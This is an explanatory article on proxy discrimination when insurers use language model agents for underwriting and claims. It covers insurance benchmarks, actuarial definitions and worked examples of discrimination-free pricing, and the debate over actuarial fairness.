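# Proxy discrimination by language model agents in insurance underwriting and claims

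## How insurers decide, and where language model agents come in

Proxy discrimination in insurance is, roughly, the use of lawful information, such as an address, because it stands in for a trait the law forbids insurers to use, such as race. The problem is older than artificial intelligence, but it takes a new form when an insurer hands part of a decision to a language model agent. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that can read and write prose. In an agent, the model reads a file, calls tools or databases, and recommends or makes a decision.

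A prohibited characteristic is a trait that the law bars an insurer from using in a given decision. Race is the usual example, but the list varies by state and by line of insurance. Permitted data are information an insurer may lawfully use, such as a driving record. A proxy is an item of permitted data that is statistically associated with a prohibited characteristic. Where neighborhoods are racially segregated, a ZIP code is a proxy for race, even if the insurer collects it only to look up local theft rates.

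### One auto policy, from application to claim

Suppose a nurse moves to a new city and applies to insure a used sedan. The insurer first underwrites the application, meaning it assesses the risk, groups the nurse with applicants of similar risk and decides whether to offer a policy. It then rates the policy by setting a price for that group. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the standard-setting body of the state insurance regulators, explains both steps in its consumer guide, *Regulatory Resources for Consumers on Personal Lines Pricing and Underwriting* (2023). The guide defines a rating factor as a specific characteristic of the customer that the insurer uses to set the premium.

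The application form supplies the first data: the nurse's name and age, the address where the car stays overnight, the make and model, whether the car is for commuting or pleasure, the other drivers in the household, and any earlier insurance. Some companies also ask for the applicant's job and education. The form may also include gender, which some states forbid insurers to use in rating and others allow.

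The insurer also gets data from third parties. The motor vehicle department supplies the nurse's driving record, and usually only the last three to five years count. A claims database shows what the nurse has claimed from other insurers. A credit bureau supplies the data for a credit-based insurance score. According to NAIC, this score predicts the likelihood of an insurance claim, whereas an ordinary credit score predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. R Street Institute's *Determining Auto and Homeowner Insurance Prices* reports that about 95 percent of auto insurers use such scores in the states that allow it. California, Hawaii, Maryland, Michigan and Massachusetts prohibit or limit them. If the nurse agrees to telematics, a phone app or a device in the car reports speed, braking, time of day and sometimes location for as long as the policy runs.

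Eight months later another car hits the sedan at an intersection, and the insurer's file begins to fill with evidence about the crash. NAIC's *What You Should Know About Filing an Auto Claim* (2022) tells drivers to write down the other driver's name, address and insurer, the names of witnesses, and the exact place and time. It also tells them to note skid marks and weather, and to photograph or sketch the scene. The insurer assigns a claims adjuster, an employee or outside contractor, who assesses the damage and determines the payment. Both drivers' insurers investigate who was at fault. If the drivers disagree and no neutral witness saw the crash, the insurers may need a police report before they can decide. If the nurse claims under the collision coverage in the nurse's own policy, with repairs of $4,200 and a deductible (the part the customer pays) of $500, the insurer pays $3,700. The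 claim then becomes part of the nurse's history and can affect the next premium and the insurer's decision to renew.

The application is mostly boxes and numbers, while the claim file is mostly prose and pictures. Until recently, this difference greatly affected what a computer could do with each.

### A fixed list of variables, and an agent without one

Most auto insurers set prices with generalized linear models, statistical formulas that the industry took up in the 1990s. In a common version the insurer starts from a base rate and multiplies it by one number for each rating factor:

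premium = base rate × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

With a base rate of $800, a multiplier of 1.20 for the nurse's territory and 0.90 for a clean driving record, the premium is $864. A fact that is not on the list does not affect the price. Anyone who has the table of multipliers can change only the territory and calculate the exact difference in premium. Such a model does include proxies, since territory and credit history are both among the thirteen main auto rating factors that NAIC (2023) lists, but each is named in the model, so a regulator can question it.

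Free text used to reach these models only after people had summarized it. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes how claims staff read medical records and adjusters' notes and code what they find into categories, which actuaries then work from. The coding loses detail. It also filters out, probably unintentionally, remarks that fit no category, such as one about a claimant's accent or church.

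A language model can read the note itself, the email that came with the application and, if it handles images, the photographs of the car with the street behind it. These details can influence the output without anyone selecting them as variables, and nobody can look up in a table how much weight each one had. The model may also give different answers for the same file on different days.

A language model agent takes actions as well as reading text. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave regulators working definitions of three kinds of AI, according to the minutes in NAIC (2026). Predictive AI scores, ranks or flags something inside a well-defined process. Generative AI summarizes, drafts or extracts. Agentic AI works through a series of steps toward a goal and uses tools on the way. In practice, the agent runs in a loop in which the model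 writes out a step of reasoning, queries a database, reads the result, and then queries again, asks a person a question or gives its answer. So the agent, unlike a pricing formula, chooses some of its own evidence.

An agent of this kind can affect the nurse's policy at six points.

| Point in the chain | What the agent can do | What it means for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or decline | Recommend a policy, a refusal or a referral to a human underwriter | Coverage, no coverage or a wait |
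| Risk tier | Place the applicant in a better or worse group | A lower or higher premium |
| More documents | Ask for further proof of address, use or ownership | Extra work, and sometimes an abandoned application |
| Fraud referral | Send the claim to investigators | Delay and closer questioning |
| Eligibility | Find that the policy does or does not cover the loss | A payable claim or a denial |
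| Payout | Propose or set the amount | More or less money |

Document requests and fraud referrals are easy to overlook because neither is a refusal. An applicant who gives up after the third document request is not counted as declined, and a claimant who is paid in full four months late because of a fraud referral is still counted as paid.

How much this matters depends on how much authority the insurer gives the system. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), a trade report on the same meeting, contrasts a system that prepares a claim summary for an adjuster with one that routes and pays claims. The first only assists the adjuster, but it still has some influence because its summary affects which details the adjuster sees.

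### What an underwriting agent does, and how reliably

*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) presents UNDERWRITE, a test in which an agent assists a human underwriter at a fictional insurer. The researchers work at Snorkel AI, a company that makes data and benchmarks for AI developers, and they designed the test with professionally certified underwriters. The applicants are small businesses seeking commercial insurance. The agent has a database of nine tables, descriptions of those tables, and written guidelines containing the insurer's own rules, which it could not have learned anywhere else.

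The agent performs six types of task: judging whether an applicant is "in appetite" (the kind of business the insurer wants), judging whether it counts as a small business, choosing its industry code, suggesting other products to offer it, proposing policy limits, and proposing deductibles. The file contains the company's name and location, a description of its operations, its staff, revenue and payroll, and, where relevant, its vehicles and property. A second language model plays the underwriter and gives at most two facts per reply, so the agent has to ask for what it needs.

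Deciding whether a company is a small business is one of the harder tasks, because a mistake at any of several steps can make the answer wrong. The agent has to find the firm's industry code in the 2022 edition of the official classification, convert it to the 2012 edition using two other tables, look up whether the federal threshold for that industry is based on employees or revenue, ask the underwriter for the relevant figure, and compare it with the threshold.

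Dsouza and colleagues tested 13 models on 300 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, with 90.3 percent of final answers correct in the results table (the paper's text gives 88.3). GPT-5 and Grok 4 each reached 83.3 percent, and the two weakest models reached 30 percent. In 32 percent of conversations, the agent made at least one faulty tool call, such as a query that the database rejected. Even the three most accurate models did so in 20 to 40 percent of their conversations. After a faulty call, the better agents were more likely to look up how the tool worked and try again.

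In 58 to 66 percent of the cases where the task was to recommend further coverage, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano offered products that the fictional insurer does not sell. These products are common in the real industry, and the models had evidently learned about them in training. Accuracy also fell when the right answer depended on the insurer's private rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to perfect when the right answer was least surprising and 66 percent correct when it was most surprising. So an agent can apply general knowledge to a file even when its instructions and tools call for something else. In UNDERWRITE that knowledge concerned insurance products, but language models have also learned a great deal about names, neighborhoods and the people associated with them.

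The agents were less consistent than their headline scores suggest. The researchers ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to four times on the same tasks and counted a success only if every run was correct. With four runs, the score was roughly 20 percent lower than with one. This makes it harder to test for bias by changing one detail of a file, because a different decision may come from the changed detail or from the agent's variation between runs.

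Newer models have since outperformed these 13. GPT-5.4 leads the archived leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SnorkelUnderwrite* with 91 percent, which leaves little room to distinguish strong models. Its successor, SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, spreads incomplete evidence across the file and requires decisions that an auditor can follow. Grok 4.7 leads the new test with 30.5 percent. Snorkel AI lists this test as proprietary, so outsiders have little means of learning how models fail it.

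Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested a more cautious arrangement on 500 cases from Snorkel AI's underwriting data. Their agent reads the submission and may retrieve data but not alter it. It then recommends binding, declining or referring the case, gives supporting facts and flags unresolved issues. A second agent criticizes the draft, the first revises it, and a human underwriter makes the binding decision. Adding the critic raised accuracy from 92 to 96 percent and cut the number of risky cases the agent would have wrongly accepted from 18 to 5. The median time per case was 20 minutes, compared with 120 for the manual process, which partly explains the commercial interest.

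Claims look harder. *InsClaimBench* (2026), from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, contains 3,780 synthetic claim files in auto, property and health insurance. It splits each decision into whether the contract and the claimant qualify, what happened and why, whether the policy covers it, and how much to pay. Six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were right about whether to pay in 74 to 80 percent of cases, and right about both the decision and the amount in 48 to 73 percent. On auto claims alone, they were right about whether to pay in 76 to 87 percent of cases. All six were weakest at establishing what happened and why, which is the main question in a disputed collision. In roughly half to two thirds of all cases, depending on the model, the model was right about whether to pay but misjudged at least one of the rules that should have led to that decision, an error that a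 check on outcomes alone would miss.

All of these tests measure competence, and none compares how an agent treats different groups of applicants. An agent that is right nine times in ten gets the same score whether its mistakes fall evenly or mostly on businesses from certain neighborhoods. Even a perfect score would not rule out bias, because every task has a reference answer, and bias can most easily affect the judgment calls for which the guidelines give no answer.

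### Inferring a characteristic and acting on it

Evidence about fairness has to address two separate questions, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

A researcher can test whether a model is able to infer a prohibited characteristic such as race by giving it only permitted data, asking it to guess each applicant's race, and comparing the guesses with the truth. If the guesses are accurate, the data contain information about race and the model can extract it. The test does not show whether the model makes such inferences when it prices a policy.

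To test whether the inference changes the decision, the researcher changes only the proxy inputs in the file and records how far the decision moves. A model might easily guess race from a surname and still offer the same terms to applicants with different surnames, while another might refuse to guess when asked but treat two ZIP codes differently because of what it learned about them in training. Even a clear shift needs interpreting, because changing the ZIP code also changes the theft rate, and the insurer may lawfully charge for theft risk.

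## What proxy discrimination is and how it arises

A ZIP code can help an insurer predict claims because thieves are active there, because of who lives there, or both. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, use this difference to define proxy discrimination. Under their definition, a practice that looks neutral must disproportionately harm members of a protected group, and its usefulness to the insurer must come at least partly from that disproportionate harm. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for state insurance legislators, gives the example of an auto insurer whose algorithm counts shopping at a men's clothing store. Where people buy clothes doesn't affect how they drive, so if it predicts claims, it does so because it indicates the driver's gender.

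Prince and Schwarcz also work through a harder case, in which a life insurer's pricing model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of some cancers. If the model also included each applicant's genetic risk, group membership would probably stop predicting claims, because it mattered only as a sign of that risk. The insurer has therefore been using membership as a proxy for genetic information. If the model included race instead, membership would predict claims as well as before. Black applicants pay more, which is a disparate impact, but their race does not help the insurer predict claims, so Prince and Schwarcz do not count this as proxy discrimination by race.

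That last conclusion depends on their stated assumption that variables such as income or access to healthcare explain any difference in life expectancy between Black applicants and others. In a model without those variables, race would carry some of their predictive power, and membership in the group might then act as a proxy for race as well. So whether an input is a proxy in this sense depends on the model's other inputs, and an insurer can create proxy discrimination by leaving out a lawful variable.

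### Masking, disparate impact and broader definitions

Lawyers used to think of proxy discrimination as deliberate. When mid-twentieth-century laws barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of them instead refused to serve mostly Black areas, a practice known as redlining. Insurance textbooks of the 1950s had told underwriters to find out applicants' race and ethnicity, and later studies found that redlining did not match the areas' actual risk. A firm that uses ZIP codes to hide deliberate discrimination wants the exclusion itself, so the ZIP codes serve its purpose even if they don't help predict claims. An insurer that discriminates by proxy unintentionally wants only an accurate forecast, and may not know why the forecast works.

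Unintentional proxy discrimination can be hard to distinguish from plain disparate impact, as with credit scores. Low-income and minority customers have lower scores on average. The scores might predict claims because they indicate income, since people with little money may be more likely to claim for a loss only slightly above the deductible. In that case, Prince and Schwarcz would call using the scores proxy discrimination by income. Or the scores might predict claims because people who are careful with bills are also careful drivers. Then the insurer is measuring carefulness, and the harm to poorer customers is a side effect. Prince and Schwarcz think much of the available evidence supports this second explanation. Premiums alone can't settle the question because they would be the same either way.

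Computer scientists have proposed definitions that omit the usefulness condition. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines the problem as a system's use of proxies for protected information, which an investigator can establish by inspecting the program. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson look for any component of a model that correlates closely with a protected attribute and also influences the output. These definitions are easier to apply because nobody has to establish why an input predicts claims, but they are also broader. In a segregated city, a rating factor for territory could meet them even if all of its predictive value came from theft rates. A law article, *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, treats proxying as a matter of degree and suggests that lawmakers gradually develop caps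 on how much "proxy power" a variable may have.

### Why a model finds substitutes

Prince and Schwarcz argue that removing a prohibited characteristic from the data does little good when the characteristic predicts claims. A developer trains a predictive model on past customers whose claims are known, and the training procedure gives weight to any input that reduces prediction error, whether or not anyone can explain why it does. If genetic risk predicts claims and the developer withholds the test results, anything that carries information about genetic risk will receive weight. The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act therefore also bars health insurers and employers from using family history, an obvious substitute. But a model may still get the same information, a little less accurately, from television habits, spending or location data, or from a combination that no human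 reviewer would recognize.

In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in a simulation. They generated a health insurance portfolio of 100,000 people in which women aged 20 to 40 had birth-related costs and 80 percent of smokers were women, a figure chosen for illustration. A neural network with access to gender correctly learned that smoking was unrelated to the cost of childbirth. When they retrained the network without gender, it charged smokers more for childbirth.

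Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination virtually inevitable, but only for traits that are "directly predictive", meaning that no lawful data available to the model capture the same information better. The trait may cause the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease, or it may be linked to a cause that nobody can yet measure well, as when young women have fewer crashes because they drive more carefully. Proxy discrimination is easier to prevent when the trait stands in for something that can be measured. For example, if an employer wants tall workers, a model that lacks data on height may use shopping habits to infer sex and sex to infer height. It would stop doing so if it had the height data. Telematics could similarly reduce the need to infer careful driving from sex by measuring it directly. Where a trait has no link to the outcome, Prince and Schwarcz say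 that proxy discrimination by a predictive model is impossible, although disparate impact can still occur.

They concede that real cases mix all of these. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons, partly because they smoke and drink less, and partly for social reasons that are hard to quantify, so a life insurer's model could use first names as a proxy for sex in all three ways at once. This makes it very difficult to predict how much a given model will rely on proxies. "Inevitable" describes a tendency, not its size, and the effect can be small on actual insurance data.

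### Three prices

To measure the effect, one needs to know what the price would have been without it. Lindholm and colleagues define three prices for this purpose. Let X be a customer's permitted data, D the prohibited characteristic and Y the cost of the customer's claims, and let E[Y | …] be the expected cost given whatever follows the bar.

The best-estimate price uses everything:

μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]

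It is the most accurate price, and it discriminates directly. The unawareness price leaves D out:

μ(x) = E[Y | X = x] = Σ μ(x, d) × P(D = d | X = x)

The sum runs over the possible values of d. The right-hand side shows where the trouble lies: a price that ignores D is still an average of the best-estimate prices, and the weights are the probabilities of belonging to each group given the permitted data. Nobody has to calculate these probabilities. They enter by themselves when a model learns the average cost at each x. The discrimination-free price replaces them with weights q(d) that are the same for every customer:

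h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × q(d)

The usual choice for q(d) is each group's share of the whole portfolio.

Suppose an insurer has the same number of customers in two ZIP codes, North and South. Group 1 makes up 80 percent of the customers in North and 20 percent in South, and the rest belong to group 0. A member of group 1 costs the insurer $600 a year on average and a member of group 0 costs $400, wherever they live. The unawareness price is 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = $560 in North and 0.2 × 600 + 0.8 × 400 = $440 in South. Each group makes up half of the portfolio, so the discrimination-free price is 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 400 = $500 in both places. The $120 difference between the unawareness prices comes entirely from the mix of groups in each ZIP code, because location itself does not affect risk here.

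Proxy discrimination requires two conditions, according to Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026) in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*. The permitted data must carry information about the group, and the group must affect expected cost once the permitted data are known. If both groups have an expected cost of $500, the unawareness price is $500 in both North and South, however segregated the two areas are. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives a similar example in which the best-estimate and unawareness prices are identical and the makeup of the portfolio is irrelevant. Showing that a model can guess race from an address therefore establishes only the first condition.

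### Separating risk from proxying

Now suppose that living in North itself adds $100 to the cost of insuring each customer, for instance because more cars are stolen there. A member of group 1 then costs $700 in North and $600 in South, and a member of group 0 costs $500 in North and $400 in South.

| Price | North | South | Average paid by group 1 | Average paid by group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
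| Best-estimate | $700 (group 1), $500 (group 0) | $600 (group 1), $400 (group 0) | $680 | $420 |
| Unawareness | $660 | $440 | $616 | $484 |
| Discrimination-free | $600 | $500 | $580 | $520 |

The unawareness prices are $220 apart. The discrimination-free prices are $100 apart, which is the cost of the thefts, so the other $120 is the proxy effect. Abootalebi and colleagues separate the two effects by combining the costs of one place with the population of another. With North's costs and South's mix of groups, the price would be 0.2 × 700 + 0.8 × 500 = $540. The step from South's $440 to $540 changes only the risk, and the step from $540 to North's $660 changes only the mix. The order of the two steps makes no difference here, but it does when the cost gap between the groups varies from place to place. For changes of this kind, they divide the total using Aumann–Shapley attribution, a rule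 from cooperative game theory.

The last row of the table shows that removing the proxy effect does not remove disparate impact. Group 1 still pays $60 more on average, because more of its members live where cars are stolen. An insurer that wanted equal averages would have to stop charging for theft or charge each group differently for it.

In *What is fair?*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) define this idea formally. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it gives the same prices in any two portfolios that differ only in where the members of each group live. Both portfolios must have the same expected cost for every kind of customer, the same share of each group and the same number of customers in each ZIP code. If the two groups are spread evenly over North and South, the unawareness prices move from $660 and $440 to $600 and $500, although no customer's risk has changed.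 The discrimination-free prices do not change.

This definition does not require harm to a group, which is its most serious difference from Prince and Schwarcz's. Suppose the extra cost is $120 and falls in South instead. The unawareness price is then $560 in both places, both groups pay the same, and by Prince and Schwarcz's first condition there is no proxy discrimination. But the discrimination-free prices are $500 in North and $620 in South. Customers in North pay $60 too much because of who their neighbors are, and this happens to cancel the extra risk in South. Lindholm and colleagues point out that proxying can hide differences between groups as well as widen them, and an auditor who compared only average premiums would find nothing wrong in this portfolio. Prince and Schwarcz's condition suits laws meant to prevent bad outcomes for particular groups, but the definition without it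 is better for judging how a model arrives at its prices.

In an illustration from Lindholm and colleagues' 2022 paper, women make up 85 percent of smokers and 30 percent of non-smokers, and they claim more often than men. Ignoring gender gives 0.229 expected claims per smoker and 0.176 per non-smoker. The discrimination-free figures are 0.200 and 0.184, so about 70 percent of the apparent effect of smoking was due to gender. The discrimination-free prices fall slightly short in total, covering 110.77 claims when 112 occurred, because the gap between women and men differs between smokers and non-smokers. An insurer can close the shortfall by raising the weight on women, which is the same for every customer, from 44.8 to 48.3 percent.

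*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) offers another correction, which makes the price less sensitive to the prohibited characteristic. In its example, the premium for the riskiest policyholders rises above even the best-estimate price for men, the costlier group. The price without proxying therefore depends partly on which correction is chosen, and a regulator who wanted to enforce such a price would have to specify the correction.

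### Pope and Sydnor's remedy

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had earlier proposed what Lindholm and colleagues describe as essentially the same procedure, in the language of regression. For the example with theft in North, an insurer that leaves the group out of its data will fit this formula, in which North is 1 for customers there and 0 for the others:

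cost = 440 + 220 × North

Statisticians call the result omitted variable bias. The coefficient of 220 contains the true 100 plus 120 that belongs to the missing variable, namely the group difference of 200 times the difference in population, 0.8 − 0.2. Pope and Sydnor's first step is therefore to put the prohibited characteristic into the model:

cost = 400 + 100 × North + 200 × group

When the model includes the group, the ZIP code keeps only its own predictive power. The second step removes individual information about the group. Deleting the last term would make premiums $100 too low on average, so the insurer instead sets the group variable to the portfolio average, 0.5, for every customer. This gives 500 + 100 × North, or $600 and $500 as before. Banning ZIP codes would also end the proxying, but everyone would then pay $550 regardless of theft risk. Pope and Sydnor present greater accuracy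 as the method's main advantage over such bans.

The remedy requires the insurer to know each customer's group while it builds the model. Prince and Schwarcz worry that an insurer that measures how well race predicts claims may be tempted to use the result. They also worry that a law requiring the procedure could face a constitutional challenge because it would make companies process people by race, and they doubt that regulators have the expertise to check that insurers do it properly. Lindholm and colleagues add that insurers could probably collect data on gender but would have difficulty collecting it on religion or sexual orientation, and that customers might not answer truthfully. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) covers cases where the insurer has such attributes only in a privacy-protected form.

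Neither remedy settles whether insurers should be allowed to use accurate proxies. Both also assume a model that estimates cost from a known set of inputs. A language model agent may not work that way, and how the proxy enters the decision matters.

### Fine-tuning on past losses or decisions

An insurer can fine-tune a language model by continuing its training on the insurer's own records. If each example pairs an application with the claims that followed, training moves the model's output toward the expected cost given the file. That expected cost is the unawareness price, with text as part of X, so the classical theory applies. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes a more modest design to which the theory also applies. A language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the insurer fits an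 ordinary pricing formula to its claims to determine how much weight to give the numbers. A single number in an embedding may have no meaning that anyone can name, so a regulator may find no equivalent of "territory" to question.

Text also makes the correction harder to calculate. The discrimination-free price requires an expected cost for each group at every value of x, including combinations of group and x that never occur. In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, no men have a degree from a girls' college, so no data exist on what such men would cost. Their simplest solution is to drop the education variable. Free text contains many such details, such as a pregnancy or a post as an imam, and an insurer cannot drop them one by one.

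Fine-tuning on past decisions has a different problem, because the model learns to predict what underwriters or adjusters did, whether or not they were right. Suppose that for years underwriters added $100 to every quote in North because most residents belonged to group 1. Group 0 residents of North paid the surcharge too, so a regression that includes the group would still attribute the $100 to the ZIP code. Pope and Sydnor's procedure would then carry it into the new prices as if it reflected theft losses. Prince and Schwarcz mention other researchers' related warning that the method may not suit disparities that come from bias. Records of actual losses would show that the surcharge had no basis, provided the insurer had kept enough customers in North for a reliable comparison.

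### Associations from pretraining

An insurer can also use an unmodified general-purpose model, with its guidelines in the instructions and no training on losses. The model's associations with a name or a neighborhood then come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text. In the earlier case where both groups cost $500 everywhere, all three prices are $500 in North and South. If the agent suggests $530 in North because the text it learned from links the neighborhood's name with trouble, none of the three prices includes the extra $30, since each is an average of expected costs. Training a pricing model on enough of the insurer's claims would remove such an error, because the error makes predictions worse, but an agent that never receives the claims is not corrected in this way.

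This is closer to stereotyping than to the process that Prince and Schwarcz describe. It resembles the habits of the human underwriters they mention in a footnote, who relied on stereotypes about occupations and cultures without empirical support. It also fits their definition badly, because an association that predicts nothing does not help an insurer set accurate prices, and they hold that proxy discrimination by a predictive model requires a link between trait and outcome. The broader definitions do cover it, because they require only that the system use a proxy. Someone who looked only for "rational" proxy discrimination would miss this kind, which does harm and benefits nobody, including the insurer.

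Some associations from pretraining have a factual basis. Language models' training data also includes accident statistics and actuarial textbooks, and what they learned about young drivers may be roughly right. Distinguishing a stereotype from a sound generalization requires comparing the size of the effect on the agent's decision with the difference in losses, because the output alone doesn't reveal which it is. Pretraining swayed some agents' product advice in the UNDERWRITE test, but developers train models specifically to avoid offensive generalizations about groups, so experiments are needed to measure the size and even the direction of any effect on decisions about people.

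### Data the agent fetches

In the theory, the permitted data X are fixed before anyone sets a price. An agent with tools can add to X, and the additions may help it infer the customer's group more accurately. In the first version of the example, without the thefts, a customer in North has an 80 percent chance of belonging to group 1 based on ZIP code alone, and the unawareness price is $560. If a search of public records raises the probability to 95 percent, the price becomes 0.95 × 600 + 0.05 × 400 = $590. If the agent were certain, the price would be $600, the same as if the insurer had used the prohibited characteristic openly. Lindholm and colleagues state the general result that the unawareness price approaches the best-estimate price as the permitted data come closer to determining D.

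More data can also reduce proxy discrimination. If group 1 costs more only because its members drive longer distances, an agent that retrieves mileage records gains nothing by guessing the group. Prince and Schwarcz argue that, for predictive models in general, extra data reduce proxying when the data measure the real cause and increase it when the trait itself remains the best available predictor. They doubt that the reduction is worth the loss of privacy.

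An agent may also fetch different data for different people, which the three prices do not account for. It might check court records for an applicant in North but not for one in South with an identical form, or ask only one of them for proof of address. Whatever it finds then counts against the person it investigated. An auditor who recalculated the price from the finished file could find it correct, because the unequal treatment happened earlier, when the agent chose what to look up.

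## The dispute over actuarial fairness

In the earlier theft example, an insurer that charges $660 in North can defend the price by pointing out that its customers there cost $660 a year on average. This defense rests on actuarial fairness, the principle that each person's premium should match their expected cost to the insurer. How broadly this principle applies largely determines whether the insurer should have to remove the part of the price that comes from the mix of groups.

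### The case for charging by cost

The oldest argument is equal treatment. In 1909 the Kansas insurance regulator called a rating fair if it treated similar people the same way (Barry and Charpentier 2022, *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*). Under the NAIC's model rating law, price differences are unfair if they "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses", so people are similar if their expected costs are the same. Frees and Huang (2021), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, trace the concern to the nineteenth century, when rich and powerful customers could bargain for lower rates than their risk warranted.

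A more practical argument comes from competition. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers cost $300 a year, half cost $600, and everyone pays $450. A rival that can tell them apart offers the cheaper drivers $350 and takes them. The first insurer is left with the $600 drivers and must raise its price or lose money. This is a form of adverse selection, in which a price attracts mainly the customers for whom it is too low. If the cheaper drivers leave gradually, each departure raises the premium for those who remain and drives more of the cheaper ones out. Economists call this a death spiral.

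Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026) say in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* that actuarial fairness also protects solvency. This mostly repeats the argument about customers leaving, because the flat $450 premium covers all claims as long as nobody leaves. In *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) construct a range of prices, from purely cost-based to fully shared, that keep the insurer solvent.

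Finally, basing prices on expected cost gives customers a reason to reduce their risk. A discount for sprinklers, for example, encourages a building's owner to install them. Incentives only work on things a customer can change, so this argument supports charging by mileage much better than charging by address.

How readily customers would leave is an empirical question. Frees and Huang cite a 1991 study that documented harm to the Massachusetts auto market after regulators held rates down and narrowed the gaps between them. Xin and Huang (2024), in *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing*, found little risk of adverse selection in 100,000 French auto policies, with gender as the prohibited characteristic. They compared ordinary prices with prices adjusted toward equality between men and women, and looked at the actual claims of the customers most likely to switch. If only one insurer adopted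 the adjusted prices, it would tend to lose drivers with higher claims and gain drivers with lower claims, the opposite of adverse selection. But even without the adjustment, the average premium for the sex that paid less was at least 80 percent of the average for the other, so the result is weak evidence about groups whose costs differ more.

### Classes that insurers choose

These arguments assume that each person has an expected cost that the premium can match. In *Fairness and Risk*, Baumann and Loi (2023) defend risk-based pricing but concede that nobody can measure an individual's risk. The nurse from the first section belongs to several classes at once, defined by age, car model and ZIP code. Each class has its own average cost, and a year of driving produces only one outcome, which is partly luck. The nurse's expected cost therefore depends on which classes the insurer uses.

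Insurers have not always chosen risk classifications based on evidence. Barry and Charpentier describe underwriting manuals from the 1970s that portrayed women as unreliable workers who could not make financial decisions. They also cite the historian Horan, who argues that insurers' categories followed political trends and social values as well as facts about risk. Since different classifications can predict about equally well, an insurer can often avoid a harmful one.

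Accurate risk classes can still perpetuate an old injustice. Frees and Huang quote an account of redlining in which insurers refuse to serve a neighborhood, so banks become wary of it, investment dries up, and the area becomes even riskier. An insurer that later measured high losses there would partly be measuring the effects of the earlier refusals.

Other traits predict losses but are outside a person's control. This influenced the 2011 European case that ended sex-based premiums. However, control is hard to judge in practice. Some people regard living in a flood-prone area as a choice, while others argue that poorer households can't afford to live anywhere else.

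Critics also object that finer classes leave less for insurance to do. Let Y be a customer's claims and Θ everything that determines that customer's risk. The variance of claims then splits in two:

Var[Y] = E[Var[Y | Θ]] + Var[E[Y | Θ]]

The first term is luck, which the insurer carries. The second is the difference in risk between customers. The pool shares this difference under a flat premium, but customers carry it themselves under perfectly cost-based premiums. Côté and colleagues point out that an insurer that could foresee every claim might charge each customer exactly their own losses, leaving no risk to transfer.

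Baumann and Loi reply that the promise of private insurance is to share bad luck, not to make low-risk people subsidize high-risk people, since low-risk people might not join on those terms. This reply is strongest for voluntary products, but most American drivers must buy liability insurance by law, and Frees and Huang observe that people judge fairness differently when they have to buy a product. The Actuarial Standards Board (2005), which writes professional standards for American actuaries, conceded in *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* that there is "no general agreement" on what counts as fair discrimination.

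### Any variable that predicts losses

On the most permissive view, a proxy is fair if it predicts claims, whatever the reason. This view rules out astrological signs but allows ZIP codes, credit scores and, if applied literally, race.

By 1896, Massachusetts had barred life insurers from charging Black and white customers different rates. That year, with support from the insurer Prudential, Frederick Hoffman published figures showing higher mortality among Black Americans. He argued that equal rates would be inequitable and that insurers could therefore comply with the ban only by refusing to insure Black people. If fairness requires only that rates accurately reflect risk, his argument can be challenged only on its statistics.

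Few people would now defend that conclusion. The usual, narrower position is that the law may forbid using race itself, but anything else that predicts claims is fair. At a meeting with NAIC, the consumer advocate Birnbaum asked why regulators should permit practices that have the same effect as the prohibited ones. Insurers can answer that ZIP codes also help predict theft. In the North and South example, this justifies the $100 difference that comes from thefts but not the $120 proxy effect.

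Consumer advocates also use the principle of cost-based pricing. Hunter (2013), an actuary at the Consumer Federation of America, called price optimization unsound and unfair because it sets premiums by what customers will tolerate instead of what they cost to insure. Thomas, in a reply to Frees and Huang, discusses the related practice of charging renewing customers a higher markup than new ones. An insurer that does either can no longer claim that its prices simply follow risk.

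### Only variables with a causal link to loss

On a stricter view, insurers may use a variable only if it helps cause losses, or at least has an intelligible connection to them. In American lawsuits of the 1980s over sex-based auto premiums, the plaintiffs argued that women had cheaper claims because they drove fewer miles, so mileage was a legitimate factor and sex was a rough substitute for it.

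But causes are hard to prove. As late as 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a shared genetic disposition might explain why smokers got lung cancer, and life insurers did not adopt smoking as a factor until the 1980s. Hoffman also claimed to have found an innate cause where others would have looked at living conditions. "Intuitive" connections are even weaker. At hearings on credit-based insurance scores, insurers attributed the scores' success to carefulness and public representatives attributed it to income, and both explanations are easy to believe.

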